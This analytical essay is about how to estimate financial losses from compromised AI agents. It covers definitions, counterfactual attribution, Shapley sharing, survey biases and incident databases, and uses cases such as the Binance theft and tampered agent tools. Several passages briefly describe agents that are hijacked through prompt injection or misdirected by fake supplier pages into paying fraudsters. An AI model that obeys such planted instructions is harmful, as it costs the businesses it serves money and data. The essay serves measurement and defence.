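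Thefts of access to AI models are harder to classify. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports a warning from Mandiant and Google's threat researchers that criminals were using stolen credentials to run AI models at other companies' expense, in some cases costing more than $100,000 in a single day. If a thief uses the stolen account only to run his own requests, he has stolen computing power without using the victim's agent. If he logs in to the victim's agent and orders it to search the company's files or make payments, he has hijacked the agent. A single break-in could include both, and then only the losses from the agent's actions should count.

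### How the total moves as the definition widens

The table adds up the published sums from these cases, starting with the narrowest definition. It is far from a complete list of incidents, but it shows roughly how much the total depends on the definition.

| Definition | Cases added | Published sum added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider hijacks or misdirects someone else's agent | The coding assistant at the software company | None | $0 |
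| Also theft of access to AI models | One day's charges at one company | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Also accidents | The accounting agent and four of Cyera's looping agents | $195,200 | $295,200 |
| Also AI that fails to prevent a crime | The Coldcard theft | $100 million | About $100.3 million |
| Also criminals' own agents | The theft of thousands of credentials | None | About $100.3 million |

The first row shows zero because nobody published the cost of the attack, but the software company lost source code and had to clean up about 100 repositories. The cases that best fit the definition may well be the ones without published costs, because stolen source code doesn't come with a dollar amount the way a cloud bill does.

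The choice of which incidents to include affects the number of incidents and the total loss very differently. Including accidents would add Cyera's 188 cases but, judging by the few with published sums, not much money. Including AI that fails to prevent a crime adds only one incident, but it accounts for more than 99% of the money in the table. A claim that losses from AI agents have risen a hundredfold could therefore be true under one definition and false under another, even if attackers have not changed what they do.

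### Attributable loss

Once an incident counts, the estimator has to decide how much of the loss to attribute to the compromised agent. Attributable loss compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise:

attributable loss = actual loss − loss that would have occurred had the agent not been compromised

The second term is the counterfactual loss. Nobody can observe it, but it is sometimes easy to estimate. In the example based on Zhou and colleagues' experiments, tampered tools raised the bill for 100,000 queries from $87 to about $57,000. The owner would have paid the $87 anyway, so the attack caused almost all of the bill.

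More often, estimating the counterfactual means guessing what the attacker would have done without the agent. Suppose a thief hijacks an agent and takes $100,000, but also has a stolen password that would have given him a 30% chance of taking the same amount without the agent. The expected counterfactual loss is $30,000, so the attributable loss is $70,000. If the password would certainly have worked, the attributable loss is zero, even though the thief used the agent to take the money.

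The right comparison also depends on the question. When the purchasing agent in the earlier example sent $20,000 to a fraudster's copy of a supplier's website, the deception caused the whole $20,000 loss, because an agent that had not been fooled would have bought the film from the real supplier. A manufacturer deciding whether to use an agent at all would need to compare it with a human clerk. If a clerk would have fallen for the same page one time in four, the expected loss with a clerk is $5,000, so replacing the clerk with the agent added $15,000 to the expected loss.

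### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance is a much harder case, and a mistake about it would affect the total more than mistakes about many smaller ones. On 29 October 2026, attackers moved about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency out of the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance called the figure preliminary, partly because cryptocurrency prices keep changing. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs separately estimated the theft at $6.36 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Pledges to Cover $6.3 Billion Loss After Hot-Wallet Hack* (2026). The $20 million difference between the estimates is only about 0.3% of the loss, but it is 400 times the accounting agent's bill.

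Binance's final loss is less certain. Its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, said about $3 billion had been frozen. By 3 November, the figure was about $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted, still subject to checks and price changes. Frozen assets are out of the thieves' reach for now but have not yet been returned to their owner.

Binance also announced that 98% of the affected token assets had been replenished by 31 October. According to *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist* (Altus, 2026), the company covered the theft from dedicated reserve funds. Like a bank's refund, this shifted the loss to the company without reducing it, so it isn't a recovery. The 98% replenished and the 45% frozen can't both be recoveries anyway, because they add up to more than the thieves took.

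| Assumption | Calculation | Loss to Binance |
|---|---|---|
| None of the frozen assets come back | $6.34bn | $6.34bn |
| All of the frozen assets come back | $6.34bn − $2.85bn | $3.49bn |
| Replenishment mistaken for recovery | 2% of $6.34bn | $0.13bn |

These figures leave out the cost of the investigation, the rebuilding of systems and the suspension of withdrawals.

The attack itself took five months. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the sequence from Binance's incident report, and EconoTimes adds some details:

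- **June.** An engineer on the wallet team, searching online for an AI coding product, downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's work and colleagues.
- **September.** Someone posing as a project director at a company that did not exist contacted a second engineer on a recruitment platform. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test to a work computer. The test contained malicious software, which Binance's defences failed to detect.
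- **20 October.** Using that computer and an internal AI tool, the attackers gained control of computers belonging to two wallet engineers. On one they found a token, a kind of digital key, that allowed them to install software on Binance's systems.
- **29 October.** With stolen credentials, they ran a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five internet-connected wallets, and they then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

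The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

In June, AI was only the bait, since an engineer looking for any other product could have downloaded the same tampered installer. The internal AI tool used in October might count. If it was an agent that could run commands on other employees' computers, and the attackers gave it instructions, they hijacked it and the incident meets the definition. If it was a search assistant the attackers used to find out which colleagues worked on wallets, it took no harmful action and the incident probably doesn't count. EconoTimes mentions "internal AI tools", which could describe either.

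### What would have happened without the AI tool

The internal AI tool may have been the only new element in the attack. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) calls fake job interviews a well-known hacking technique, and tampered downloads and stolen credentials are at least as well known.

But attributing the $6.3 billion to the AI tool assumes that the attackers would have failed without it. The tool's novelty is not evidence of that, because they might have succeeded just as easily with older tools.

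The attackers might well have succeeded anyway. They already controlled a computer inside the company, and intruders were moving from one computer to another long before AI tools existed. In June they had put malicious software on a wallet engineer's computer using only a tampered download. They also spent months on the attack, so a single obstacle in October might only have delayed them.

On the other hand, Binance caught the June intrusion and cut it off, while the October one lasted nine days and ended in the theft. Perhaps the AI tool let the attackers reach the right people quickly or without attracting attention. A slower attack would have given Binance more chances to notice them. Binance also rebuilt its internal AI tools afterwards, which suggests it saw them as a weakness, although it rebuilt the wallet system and replaced devices as well.

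Constantin reports that Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats during the year. If one attempt in 58 succeeds, and the attackers would have had to start again without the AI tool, the expected loss without the tool is only about $0.1 billion, and about $6.2 billion is attributable to the tool. The $6.2 billion figure is probably too high, because some of the 57 threats may have been minor and these attackers were already inside, so they would not have had to start again.

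No one can determine the probability from this evidence, but we can calculate what each assumed value implies. The calculations below are based on a loss of $6.3 billion and the assumption that the attackers would have taken the same amount if they had succeeded by another route.

| Chance of success without the AI tool | Expected counterfactual loss | Loss attributable to the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
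| 90% | $5.67bn | $0.63bn |
| 50% | $3.15bn | $3.15bn |
| 10% | $0.63bn | $5.67bn |

If all the frozen assets are recovered, every figure in the table falls by about 45%. Even the smallest would be several times the loss from the Coldcard theft.

### Why totals by cause exceed the loss

Suppose the theft needed the fake job interview, the AI tool, the stolen credentials and a wallet service that carried out the malicious script's instructions, and the attackers would have got nothing if any one had been missing. The loss attributable to each is then the full $6.3 billion.

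Suppose four research groups publish annual loss totals, one each for recruitment scams, compromised AI tools, stolen credentials and insecure wallet software. Each group can correctly include the whole $6.3 billion, because the theft would not have happened without the cause it studies. Adding the four totals would be a mistake, because it would count the theft four times, as $25.2 billion. This would happen even if every party had reported the theft only once.

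Attributable losses can also add up to less than the total loss. If the attackers had two complete routes to the wallets, one through the AI tool and one through a stolen password, closing only one would not have reduced the loss. Each route's attributable loss is therefore zero, although together they cost Binance $6.3 billion. A company that relied on these figures might leave both routes open because fixing either one alone would appear to save nothing.

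Agents rarely cause a loss alone. Stealing money through a hijacked payments agent may require a planted instruction, an agent that obeys it, permission for the agent to spend the money, and a bank that lets the payment through. Specialists in email security, AI safety, access control and payment fraud could each attribute the entire loss to a failure in their own field, and each may be selling a product to address it.

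### Three ways to report a shared loss

The simplest remedy is to publish two totals. "Agent involved" covers every incident in which a compromised agent played a part, and "agent necessary" covers only those where the loss would not have happened without the compromise. If the only incidents in a year were the Binance theft and the $20,000 payment for packaging film, the "involved" total would be about $6.3 billion and the "necessary" total $20,000, unless new evidence showed that the Binance attackers had needed the AI tool.

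Two totals are easy to explain, and they show how much depends on disputed cases. But they allow only a yes or a no for each incident, which is a weakness when the agent made a theft more likely without being essential to it. If an AI tool raised the attackers' chances of success from 50% to 100%, it was not strictly necessary, but leaving the theft out of the "necessary" total entirely would be misleading.

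An estimator can use a range for such cases. For Binance, the widest possible range is zero to $6.3 billion, and an estimator who believes that the chance of success without the tool was between 10% and 90% can narrow it to between $0.63 billion and $5.67 billion. This is still very wide because so little is known. People may quote only the top figure, much as the Cabinet Office kept Detica's £27 billion and dropped most of the caveats. Totals by cause can also still overlap, because the upper figure for each cause can be the whole loss.

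Only a sharing rule guarantees that the shares assigned to each cause add up to the total loss. The best-known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. To apply it to a loss, an analyst imagines the causes arriving one at a time and records how much each adds to the expected loss. That amount usually depends on the order, so each cause's share is the average of what it adds across all possible orders.

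A simple version of the Binance theft has two causes: the break-in (everything the attackers did without AI) and the AI tool. Assume that the break-in alone would have had a 50% chance of success and the AI tool alone would have done no harm.

| Order | Added by the break-in | Added by the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in first, then AI tool | $3.15bn | $3.15bn |
| AI tool first, then break-in | $6.3bn | $0 |
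| Average (Shapley value) | $4.725bn | $1.575bn |

The two averages add up to $6.3 billion, while the attributable losses, $6.3 billion for the break-in and $3.15 billion for the AI tool, add up to $9.45 billion. If there were instead four causes, all necessary, each would get a quarter of the loss, which also happens to be $1.575 billion.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Dividing the loss among four causes requires an expected loss for each of the 16 possible combinations, including ones nobody has ever seen. The result also depends on how finely one divides the causes. Counting the fake interview and the malicious coding test as separate causes would bring the total to five and reduce the AI tool's share to $1.26 billion, even though the facts of the theft would be the same.

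Shares are also a poor basis for decisions about safeguards. Suppose a $100,000 theft had four necessary causes, one of them a hijacked agent. A $30,000 safeguard that stopped the hijacking would have prevented the full $100,000 loss, but it would look like a waste of money if compared with the agent's Shapley share of $25,000. A company choosing safeguards should use attributable loss instead, and should not add together the savings from safeguards that would each have stopped the same theft.

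For most published estimates, the two totals, "agent involved" and "agent necessary", work best, with a range for any incident large enough to dominate them. A sharing rule makes sense mainly when the parts have to add up, as when a statistical office divides a national total among types of crime. The office should publish its list of causes with the result. The Binance theft belongs in the "agent involved" total for now, with a note that the AI tool may not have been an agent. It should stay out of the "agent necessary" total unless investigators can show that the attackers had no other practical way to reach the wallet engineers.

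## Why surveys of losses err, and in which direction

Most published figures for cybercrime losses come from surveys that ask victims how much they lost. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, a 2011 Microsoft Research paper by Florêncio and Herley, showed that one or two unchecked answers often account for most of the estimated total, and concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed" in the results. Surveys about AI agents have the same problems, and they can also miss losses because the victim of a misdirected agent may never notice them.

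### Sampling, non-response and response error

A survey starts with a population, such as all firms that use agents. The researchers contact some of these firms, and some of those reply. Let x be the true average loss in the population, y the true average among the firms contacted, r the true average among the firms that reply, and f[r] the average those firms report. The total error is:

x − f[r] = (x − y) + (y − r) + (r − f[r])

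The sampling error, x − y, arises because the firms contacted differ from the population. The non-response error, y − r, arises because the firms that reply differ from all those contacted. The response error, r − f[r], is the gap between what the replying firms lost and what they report.

Suppose firms lost $1,000 each on average, but the ones a survey contacted happened to lose only $900. Victims are more likely to reply, so the firms that reply lost $1,500 on average, and because a few exaggerate, they report an average of $2,500. Subtracting each average from the one before it gives a sampling error of $100, a non-response error of −$600 and a response error of −$1,000. The total is −$1,500, so the survey overestimates the average loss by $1,500. Contacting more firms would tend to reduce only the sampling error.

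### Why the errors don't cancel

A reported loss can't be below zero, so a firm that lost $10,000 can understate its loss by at most $10,000, but it can overstate it by any amount.

Florêncio and Herley use surveys of sexual behaviour to illustrate how a few exaggerated answers can distort an average. Men in these surveys report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners, though the two averages must be the same if there are equal numbers of men and women. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim 100 partners or more. If a man who claims 100 really had 50, it would take 16 men with the median number of partners, each reporting only half of them, to cancel his exaggeration. The women's answers expose the error here, but cybercrime surveys have no such check because they don't ask thieves how much they stole.

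Honest mistakes can distort a survey's estimate as much as lies can. In a 1983 Federal Reserve survey, one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion, or 10%, to the estimate of US household wealth.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) avoided a worse error in its 2006 survey of identity theft, which reached 4,917 people, by discarding two answers. One did not describe identity theft, and the other was inconsistent with the record. Together they would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion, bringing it to about $53 billion. Florêncio and Herley give the estimates for 2004 and 2008 as $47 billion and $54 billion, so the apparent drop in identity theft in 2006 could be mostly the result of removing two answers.

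Loss surveys can err in either direction, so Florêncio and Herley go too far in saying that the bias is always upward. Schneier on Security's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (2012) quoted an essay that made the same argument: in a survey of 5,000 people, scaled up to 200 million, one false claim of $25,000 adds $1 billion. Several readers correctly replied that a victim who lost $25,000 and didn't report it, perhaps out of embarrassment, would cancel the false claim. But that can happen only if the survey reaches someone who lost that much, whereas any respondent can invent a loss.

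### A fair sample of firms can be a poor sample of losses

A small number of victims usually suffer most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley describe this with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss of size x is proportional to x^(−α), with α greater than 2. The closer α is to 2, the more the largest losses dominate. The share W of the total that belongs to the top fraction P of the population is:

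W = P^((α−2)/(α−1))

For US household wealth, α is about 2.32, so the exponent is 0.32/1.32, or about 0.24. The richest 1% therefore hold 0.01^0.24, or about 33%, of the wealth. The bottom 90% hold roughly another third. A representative sample of 1,000 households would include about 900 from the bottom 90% and only ten from the top 1%, so it would measure the wealth of the top 1% far less accurately. The top 0.01% hold 11% of the wealth, and nine out of ten such surveys would probably include none of them.

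Sampling error of this kind usually makes an estimate too low. Suppose one firm in 10,000 loses $100 million through a compromised agent and the others lose nothing, so the true average is $10,000 per firm. About nine in ten surveys of 1,000 firms would include no victims and produce an estimate of zero. Most of the rest would include one victim and produce an average of $100,000, ten times the true figure. The errors would average out over many surveys, but that doesn't help a government that has paid for only one.

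Dividing the mean loss by the median gives a quick measure of how concentrated losses are. For a Pareto distribution with the same α as US wealth, the ratio is about 2.4. Florêncio and Herley give it as 4.12, but that appears to be the mean divided by the distribution's smallest value. The ratios they found for cybercrime were all higher.

| Data | Mean loss | Median loss | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
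| FTC identity theft survey, 2006, without the two discarded answers | $1,876 | $500 | 3.8 |
| Gartner phishing survey, 2007 | $857 | $200 | 4.3 |
| Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center | $5,580 | $575 | 9.7 |
| US Bureau of Justice Statistics identity theft surveys | Varies by type | Varies by type | Typically 10, up to 14 |

If losses are as concentrated as Gartner found, the top 1% of victims account for about 59% of them. For the FBI complaints, which come from people who chose to report a crime, the figure is 78%.

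### Rare crimes leave few useful answers

If a crime affects 2% of people, a survey of 1,000 will include about 20 victims. If losses are as concentrated as US wealth, the top 5% of victims suffer 48% of the total, so one of those 20 people accounts for about half of the estimate.

Some real surveys included even fewer victims. The FTC's 2006 survey found about 39 victims of fraud involving newly opened accounts. The research firm Javelin surveyed 4,000 people, of whom 4.25% had suffered identity theft, and 1.7% of those victims, or three people, blamed phishing.

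False answers also distort estimates more when a crime is rare. If 1% of people are real victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reported victims are fictitious. A larger survey doesn't help, because it collects more invented losses along with the real ones.

Differences in response rates matter just as much. When a crime is rare, the measured rate is approximately:

measured rate ≈ true rate × (victims' response rate ÷ non-victims' response rate)

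Gartner's 2007 survey put the rate of phishing victims about ten times higher than non-survey estimates did. Florêncio and Herley think this was because victims were more willing to answer the survey.

### A survey of firms that use agents

Suppose 200,000 firms use agents and researchers survey 1,000 of them, so each dollar of reported loss adds $200 to the national estimate. Twenty firms report a compromised agent. Nineteen lost $50,000 each, and one claims to have lost $5 million.

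- Losses reported: 19 × $50,000 + $5 million = $5.95 million
- National estimate: $5.95 million × 200 = $1.19 billion
- Contribution of the largest claim: $5 million × 200 = $1 billion

If the person who reported $5 million typed an extra zero, the correct estimate is $290 million. The researchers might also announce that the average victim lost about $300,000, even though the typical victim lost $50,000.

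Suppose the true rate of compromise is 2% but victims are three times as likely as other firms to answer. The measured rate would be (2 × 3) ÷ (2 × 3 + 98), or almost 6%, and the national estimate would be about 11,500 victims instead of 4,000. If victims were only a third as likely as other firms to answer, because lawyers had told them not to discuss the matter, the measured rate would be 0.7%.

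Estimates also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In the FTC's 2006 survey, the median victim thought the thief had obtained $500 but had personally lost nothing. Florêncio and Herley believe that the total was based on what the thief obtained, which victims could only guess. A firm asked about "losses from AI incidents" might reasonably include accidents, such as the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill without any attacker.

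### EY's $4.4 million average

The consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI, at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. It reported that 99% of the companies had lost money to AI-related risks and 64% had lost more than $1 million, and it "conservatively estimated" the average loss at $4.4 million. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) opened by extending the result to nearly every large company that had introduced AI.

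Very little of this money may have been lost through compromised agents. The most common risks were breaches of AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%), all of which can happen without an attacker. EY's *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?* also counts money spent on pilot projects that companies could not expand, so a firm that abandoned a disappointing chatbot would count as having lost money, as would one whose payments agent was hijacked. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* describes how companies supervise their agents but gives no separate figure for losses from them.

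EY gave no median, but it must be above $1 million because 64% of companies lost more than that. The mean is therefore less than 4.4 times the median, so one or two extreme answers probably did not produce the whole result. But the 99% figure suggests that EY defined losses so broadly that almost every large company had some.

The answers to EY's survey were anonymous, so nobody can compare them with the companies' accounts, and the executives may not have known the true amounts. When EY asked them to match five AI risks to the right controls, only 12% got all five right. EY uses this result to argue for more training, but it also casts doubt on the executives' estimates of what those risks cost. EY sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits if companies worry about such losses.

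National results come from much smaller samples. EY (2025) reported that every organisation surveyed in Singapore had lost money, but the sample had only 30 respondents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* gives a British average based on 100 firms. One firm that lost £29 million would account for a tenth of that average.

### IBM's $5.89 million prompt injections

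IBM's annual study of data breaches comes closer to measuring attacks on agents. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, and IBM pays for the study and analyses the results. IBM (2026) published the latest edition in July. It covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million. Breaches that involved prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average, according to *Policy without control*, Emerging Europe's close reading of the study.

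That average comes from a small number of organisations. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the previous edition, found that 13% of 600 organisations had an incident involving an AI model or application, and 17% of those, or about 13 organisations, reported prompt injection. In 2026 the share with an AI incident rose to 21%, or about 126 organisations. The two most common types of incident each affected 27% of these, so at most about 34 reported prompt injection.

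If 20 breaches involved prompt injection, a single $23 million breach would be enough to raise their average cost to $5.89 million, even if the other 19 each cost $4.99 million, the average for all breaches. The $5.89 million also covers the whole breach, in which prompt injection may have been only one step, so it is not the loss attributable to prompt injection.

IBM also does not separate agents from other AI systems, so its category can include a simple chatbot that revealed private information after a prompt injection, without using a tool. But IBM defines a breach as an event that puts confidential records at risk, which leaves out some clear cases of compromised agents. The purchasing agent that sent $20,000 to a fake packaging supplier exposed no records, so its owner would not qualify for the study.

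IBM announced that more than 20% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The study included only organisations that had already suffered a breach, so the figure is a share of those, not of all companies. Multiplying it by the number of companies in a country would give a meaningless result.

IBM leaves out very small and very large breaches so that extreme cases don't distort its averages. The 2025 edition covered breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. This excludes the incidents that may account for most of the losses. The exposure of 3.7 million customer records linked to Sears's chatbot would have been left out because it was more than 30 times the size of the largest breach covered. IBM warns against using its cost per record to estimate the cost of breaches of millions of records.

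The published figures look more precise than the answers behind them. For the 2025 edition, respondents marked their costs on a number line instead of stating amounts, which protected confidentiality and encouraged more of them to answer. Yet the 2026 edition links good identity and access control to a saving of $225,622 per breach. Emerging Europe noticed that IBM describes the costliest type of AI incident as 18% above the overall average, when its own figures work out to about 22%.

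IBM discloses most of these weaknesses. It states in its 2025 report that margins of error cannot be calculated because the sample was not scientific, that Ponemon did not test for non-response bias, and that the sample probably contains too many organisations with mature security programmes. The study also has an advantage over EY's, since Ponemon conducted almost six interviews per organisation and could hear from both finance and security staff. But IBM sells the kind of security products that the findings favour.

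Comparisons between years are especially doubtful because IBM studies different organisations each time. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, written for the law firm's clients, describes breaches related to AI as "nearly doubling". The figure rose from 13% to 21%, an increase of about 60%, and part of that increase may reflect the change in companies studied.

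### Losses that nobody noticed

A company can't report a loss it doesn't know about. In IBM's 2025 study, 13% of breached organisations said their breach involved an AI security incident, and another 8% were unsure. If all of the unsure organisations had one, the true share was 21%.

Victims often fail to notice even ordinary breaches. Organisations' own security teams and tools detected only half of the breaches in that study. Outsiders such as researchers or the police discovered 31%, and the attackers themselves revealed the other 19%. Attackers who want a ransom have to contact their victim, but a fraudster who has misdirected a purchasing agent has good reason to stay silent. Managers may not know that the agent exists. In EY's survey, about half of the companies that let employees build their own agents lacked a clear view of what those employees were doing.

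This bias counteracts the overestimate that results when victims answer more often. In the earlier example, 2% of firms have had an agent compromised, and victims are three times as likely to answer. But firms that never noticed a compromise will answer at the same rate as firms that had none, and will say that nothing happened.

| Share of victims that noticed | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
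| All | 2% | 5.8% |
| Half | 2% | 2.9% |
| One in five | 2% | 1.2% |

If about a third of victims noticed, the two errors would happen to cancel and the survey would give the right rate. The same questionnaire could therefore overestimate one type of attack and underestimate another. Companies would probably notice a missing $5 million, but an agent that pays a little too much to a fake supplier every week could go undetected for a long time. So surveys are likely to underestimate the number of incidents more than the amount of money lost.

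Better logging could also make losses appear to grow. If the share of victims that noticed the compromise rose from one in five to one in two, the measured rate would more than double with no increase in attacks.

### What surveys can measure

The security author Adam Shostack agreed with most of Florêncio and Herley's criticism but argued for a small exception. His post *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes questions about what people know from questions about what they think. Someone in a company knows its security budget or number of employees, so asking for those figures may be worthwhile. Shostack then weakened this defence by adding that the average number of security staff at five very different large companies would not help anyone make a decision. One of the paper's authors replied beneath the post that "Surveys done right are a great tool".

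Official surveys of crime victims can estimate how common a crime is. Teunissen, Voce and Smith (2021), in *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals*, surveyed 11,840 adults for the Australian Institute of Criminology about crimes such as hacking and computer viruses. They estimated that 14% of adults had been victims in the previous year. A figure like this is fairly robust to exaggeration because each respondent counts at most once, however large a loss they claim.

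Their estimate of the money stolen, A$1.9 billion, is much more fragile. Most of it came from people whose devices or data someone had accessed without permission. Among these victims, the mean loss was A$5,033, about 17 times the median of A$300. The largest reported loss was A$215,000. Each respondent represented about 1,670 adults on average, so that answer alone may have contributed about A$359 million, nearly a fifth of the total.

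Another error made the estimate too low. Of the 305 people who had lost money this way, only 171 could say how much. Teunissen and colleagues counted the other 134 losses as zero and described their estimate as conservative. Assigning each of those 134 people the median loss would add about 5% to the losses reported for this type of crime, but assigning them the mean would add 78%.

The survey was better suited to measuring defence costs than direct losses. About 3,100 people reported how much they had spent on prevention, more than ten times as many as could state a direct loss. Even so, some probably found it hard to separate security spending from ordinary computer upgrades. A survey of firms that use agents would also measure defence costs better, because most could report what they pay for monitoring but very few would have a theft to report.

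Teunissen and colleagues also published the medians, the largest answers and the number of people who didn't know their losses, so readers can see how much the total depends on a few answers. They can't do this for EY's total.

### How to repair a survey of agent losses

The simplest improvement is to survey more of the firms that could lose a lot. The US Survey of Consumer Finances does the same with wealthy households. One edition that Florêncio and Herley describe selected 3,824 households at random and added 438 from two much wealthier groups, with median net worths of about $50 million and $300 million. The researchers also worked hard to persuade these households to take part, because rich people refuse more often.

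Suppose that 1,000 of the 200,000 firms let their agents handle very large payments. A random sample of 1,000 firms would include only about five of them. The researchers could instead survey 300 of these heavy users and 700 of the other 199,000 firms. Each dollar a heavy user reported would then add $3.33 to the national total instead of $200, and a heavy user's false claim of $5 million would add about $17 million instead of $1 billion.

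The same claim from one of the other firms would now add $1.4 billion to the estimate, more than before, because each of those firms now represents 284. But if the firm's agents could spend only a few thousand dollars a month, the claim would look suspicious, and the researchers could ask for evidence. This method works only if the researchers know roughly how much money each firm's agents handle before they choose the sample.

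Checking the largest answers takes little work because there are so few of them. With 20 victims, the researchers could ask the five reporting the largest losses for bank records or an investigator's report. But checking only large claims would bias the estimate downward, because it would remove exaggerations without adding unnoticed losses. The researchers should therefore also examine the traces of some firms that reported no loss. If they found two unnoticed compromises in a random 100 such firms, the sample of 1,000 would probably contain about 20 more victims, and the true rate would be nearer 4% than 2%.

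Florêncio and Herley recommend discarding any estimate that does not come with a median or some other measure of concentration. The median is useful as a warning, but it can't replace the mean when calculating a total. In the example with 20 victims, multiplying the median loss of $50,000 by the estimated 4,000 victims nationally gives $200 million, which is far too low if the $5 million loss was real. Publishing the total with and without the largest answer ($1.19 billion and $190 million), along with the number of victims behind the total, would be more useful.

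Even a well-designed survey may need an impractically large sample to measure rare losses. In a US Department of Justice survey of 56,480 people, about 5% had been victims of identity theft, but only about 0.2% had responded to a phishing email or call. Florêncio and Herley calculated that measuring phishing losses as accurately as card fraud would require over a million respondents. For losses this rare, records from organisations that have already checked the amounts are a better source. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses data from cyber insurers instead of victims' estimates. Insurers have reason to check a large claim before paying it, but their records leave out firms that have no policy.

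## What incident records and published totals show

An estimator can collect records made at the time of an incident instead of asking firms what they lost. Other people can check these records against bank statements or original reports, which they can't do with anonymous survey answers. But these records are kept for other purposes, and none of the main kinds lists losses from compromised agents separately.

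| Kind of record | What enters it | What is missing | Sum of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press-based databases | Events that journalists write about | Small losses and victims who keep quiet | Only if an article gives one |
| Police complaints | Crimes that victims notice and choose to report | Unnoticed losses, and any agent's part in the crime | Usually, based on the victim's account |
| Company disclosures | Incidents a company must report or can't hide | Small losses and most private companies | Sometimes, and often preliminary |
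| Security firms' detection counts | Attacks and attempts that their tools can see | Whether anyone lost anything | Rarely |

### Databases built from press reports

The OECD's AI incident monitor, which listed the Coldcard theft, draws on news articles. An AI system summarises each event and explains why it counts. Entries have labels for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, but no separate field for the amount lost. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, also relies largely on news articles, but people submit them and human editors decide which to accept. Newsworthy events are more likely to appear in both collections, and a manufacturer's $20,000 loss to a fake packaging supplier would probably be missing from both.

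The OECD's monitor lists incidents and also hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* describes the launch of a product that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from customers' accounts and has no built-in limit on losses. The monitor correctly classes this as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm, but a count of all entries about agents would include it.

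Some entries give large sums for a different kind of crime. According to the OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026*, hackers stole over $600 million in cryptocurrency during the year, and groups linked to North Korea used AI to deceive people and search for weaknesses. The criminals used their own AI systems, so the money doesn't belong in a total for compromised agents. The entry also doesn't separate the thefts that needed AI from those that would have happened without it.

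The product launch and the $600 million in thefts are both labeled "Economic/Property". Counting entries by label would give them equal weight, though nobody had lost money from the launch.

### Complaints to the FBI

Police complaints are a better source for estimating financial losses because victims usually state how much they lost. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses totaling $20.9 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of these complaints were related to AI, accounting for $893 million of the losses. The FBI did not use this label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't yet show a trend.

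The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the losses in these complaints. In these scams, criminals use chatbots to talk to thousands of people at once, or show fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment. The FBI has no crime type for compromised agents, and its examples all involve criminals who use AI to deceive people.

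Some hijacked agents might appear among the five crime types that the FBI groups as cyber threats: botnets, data breaches, malware, ransomware and SIM swaps (in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number). These types accounted for only 144 of the AI-related complaints and $6.3 million in losses. But an attack that misdirected a purchasing agent would more likely appear as fraud. The manufacturer might report a non-delivery, with 609 AI-related complaints and $3.7 million in losses, or a business email compromise, with 135 complaints and $30.3 million. Its complaint would then look like one from a company whose accountant had followed instructions from a cloned voice.

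The $893 million is neither an upper nor a lower limit on losses from compromised agents. Nearly all of it could be ordinary fraud, but the true loss could be larger, since owners may never notice a compromise or may report it without mentioning AI. The FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved.

The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The listed types add up to 13,496 AI-related complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and $95 million unaccounted for. The main tables have a similar gap, perhaps because analysts assign crime types only "as appropriate".

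Even when a victim reports an attack under the correct crime type, the reported loss may omit most of the damage. Reported losses in the 3,611 ransomware complaints from 2025 totaled $32 million, an average of less than $9,000 each. The FBI says this total normally excludes lost business, working time, damaged equipment and the cost of outside help, and that some victims give no figure. The 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI had a combined reported loss of $0. If losses from hijacked agents were recorded the same way, a complaint about an agent that stopped a warehouse for two days could also show no loss.

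### What companies disclose

Companies can often measure their own losses better than anyone else, but they publish few of them. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules requiring listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. A $20,000 payment to a fraudster would not be material to a company with billions in revenue, even if its agents made such a payment every week. Private companies don't have to file these reports.

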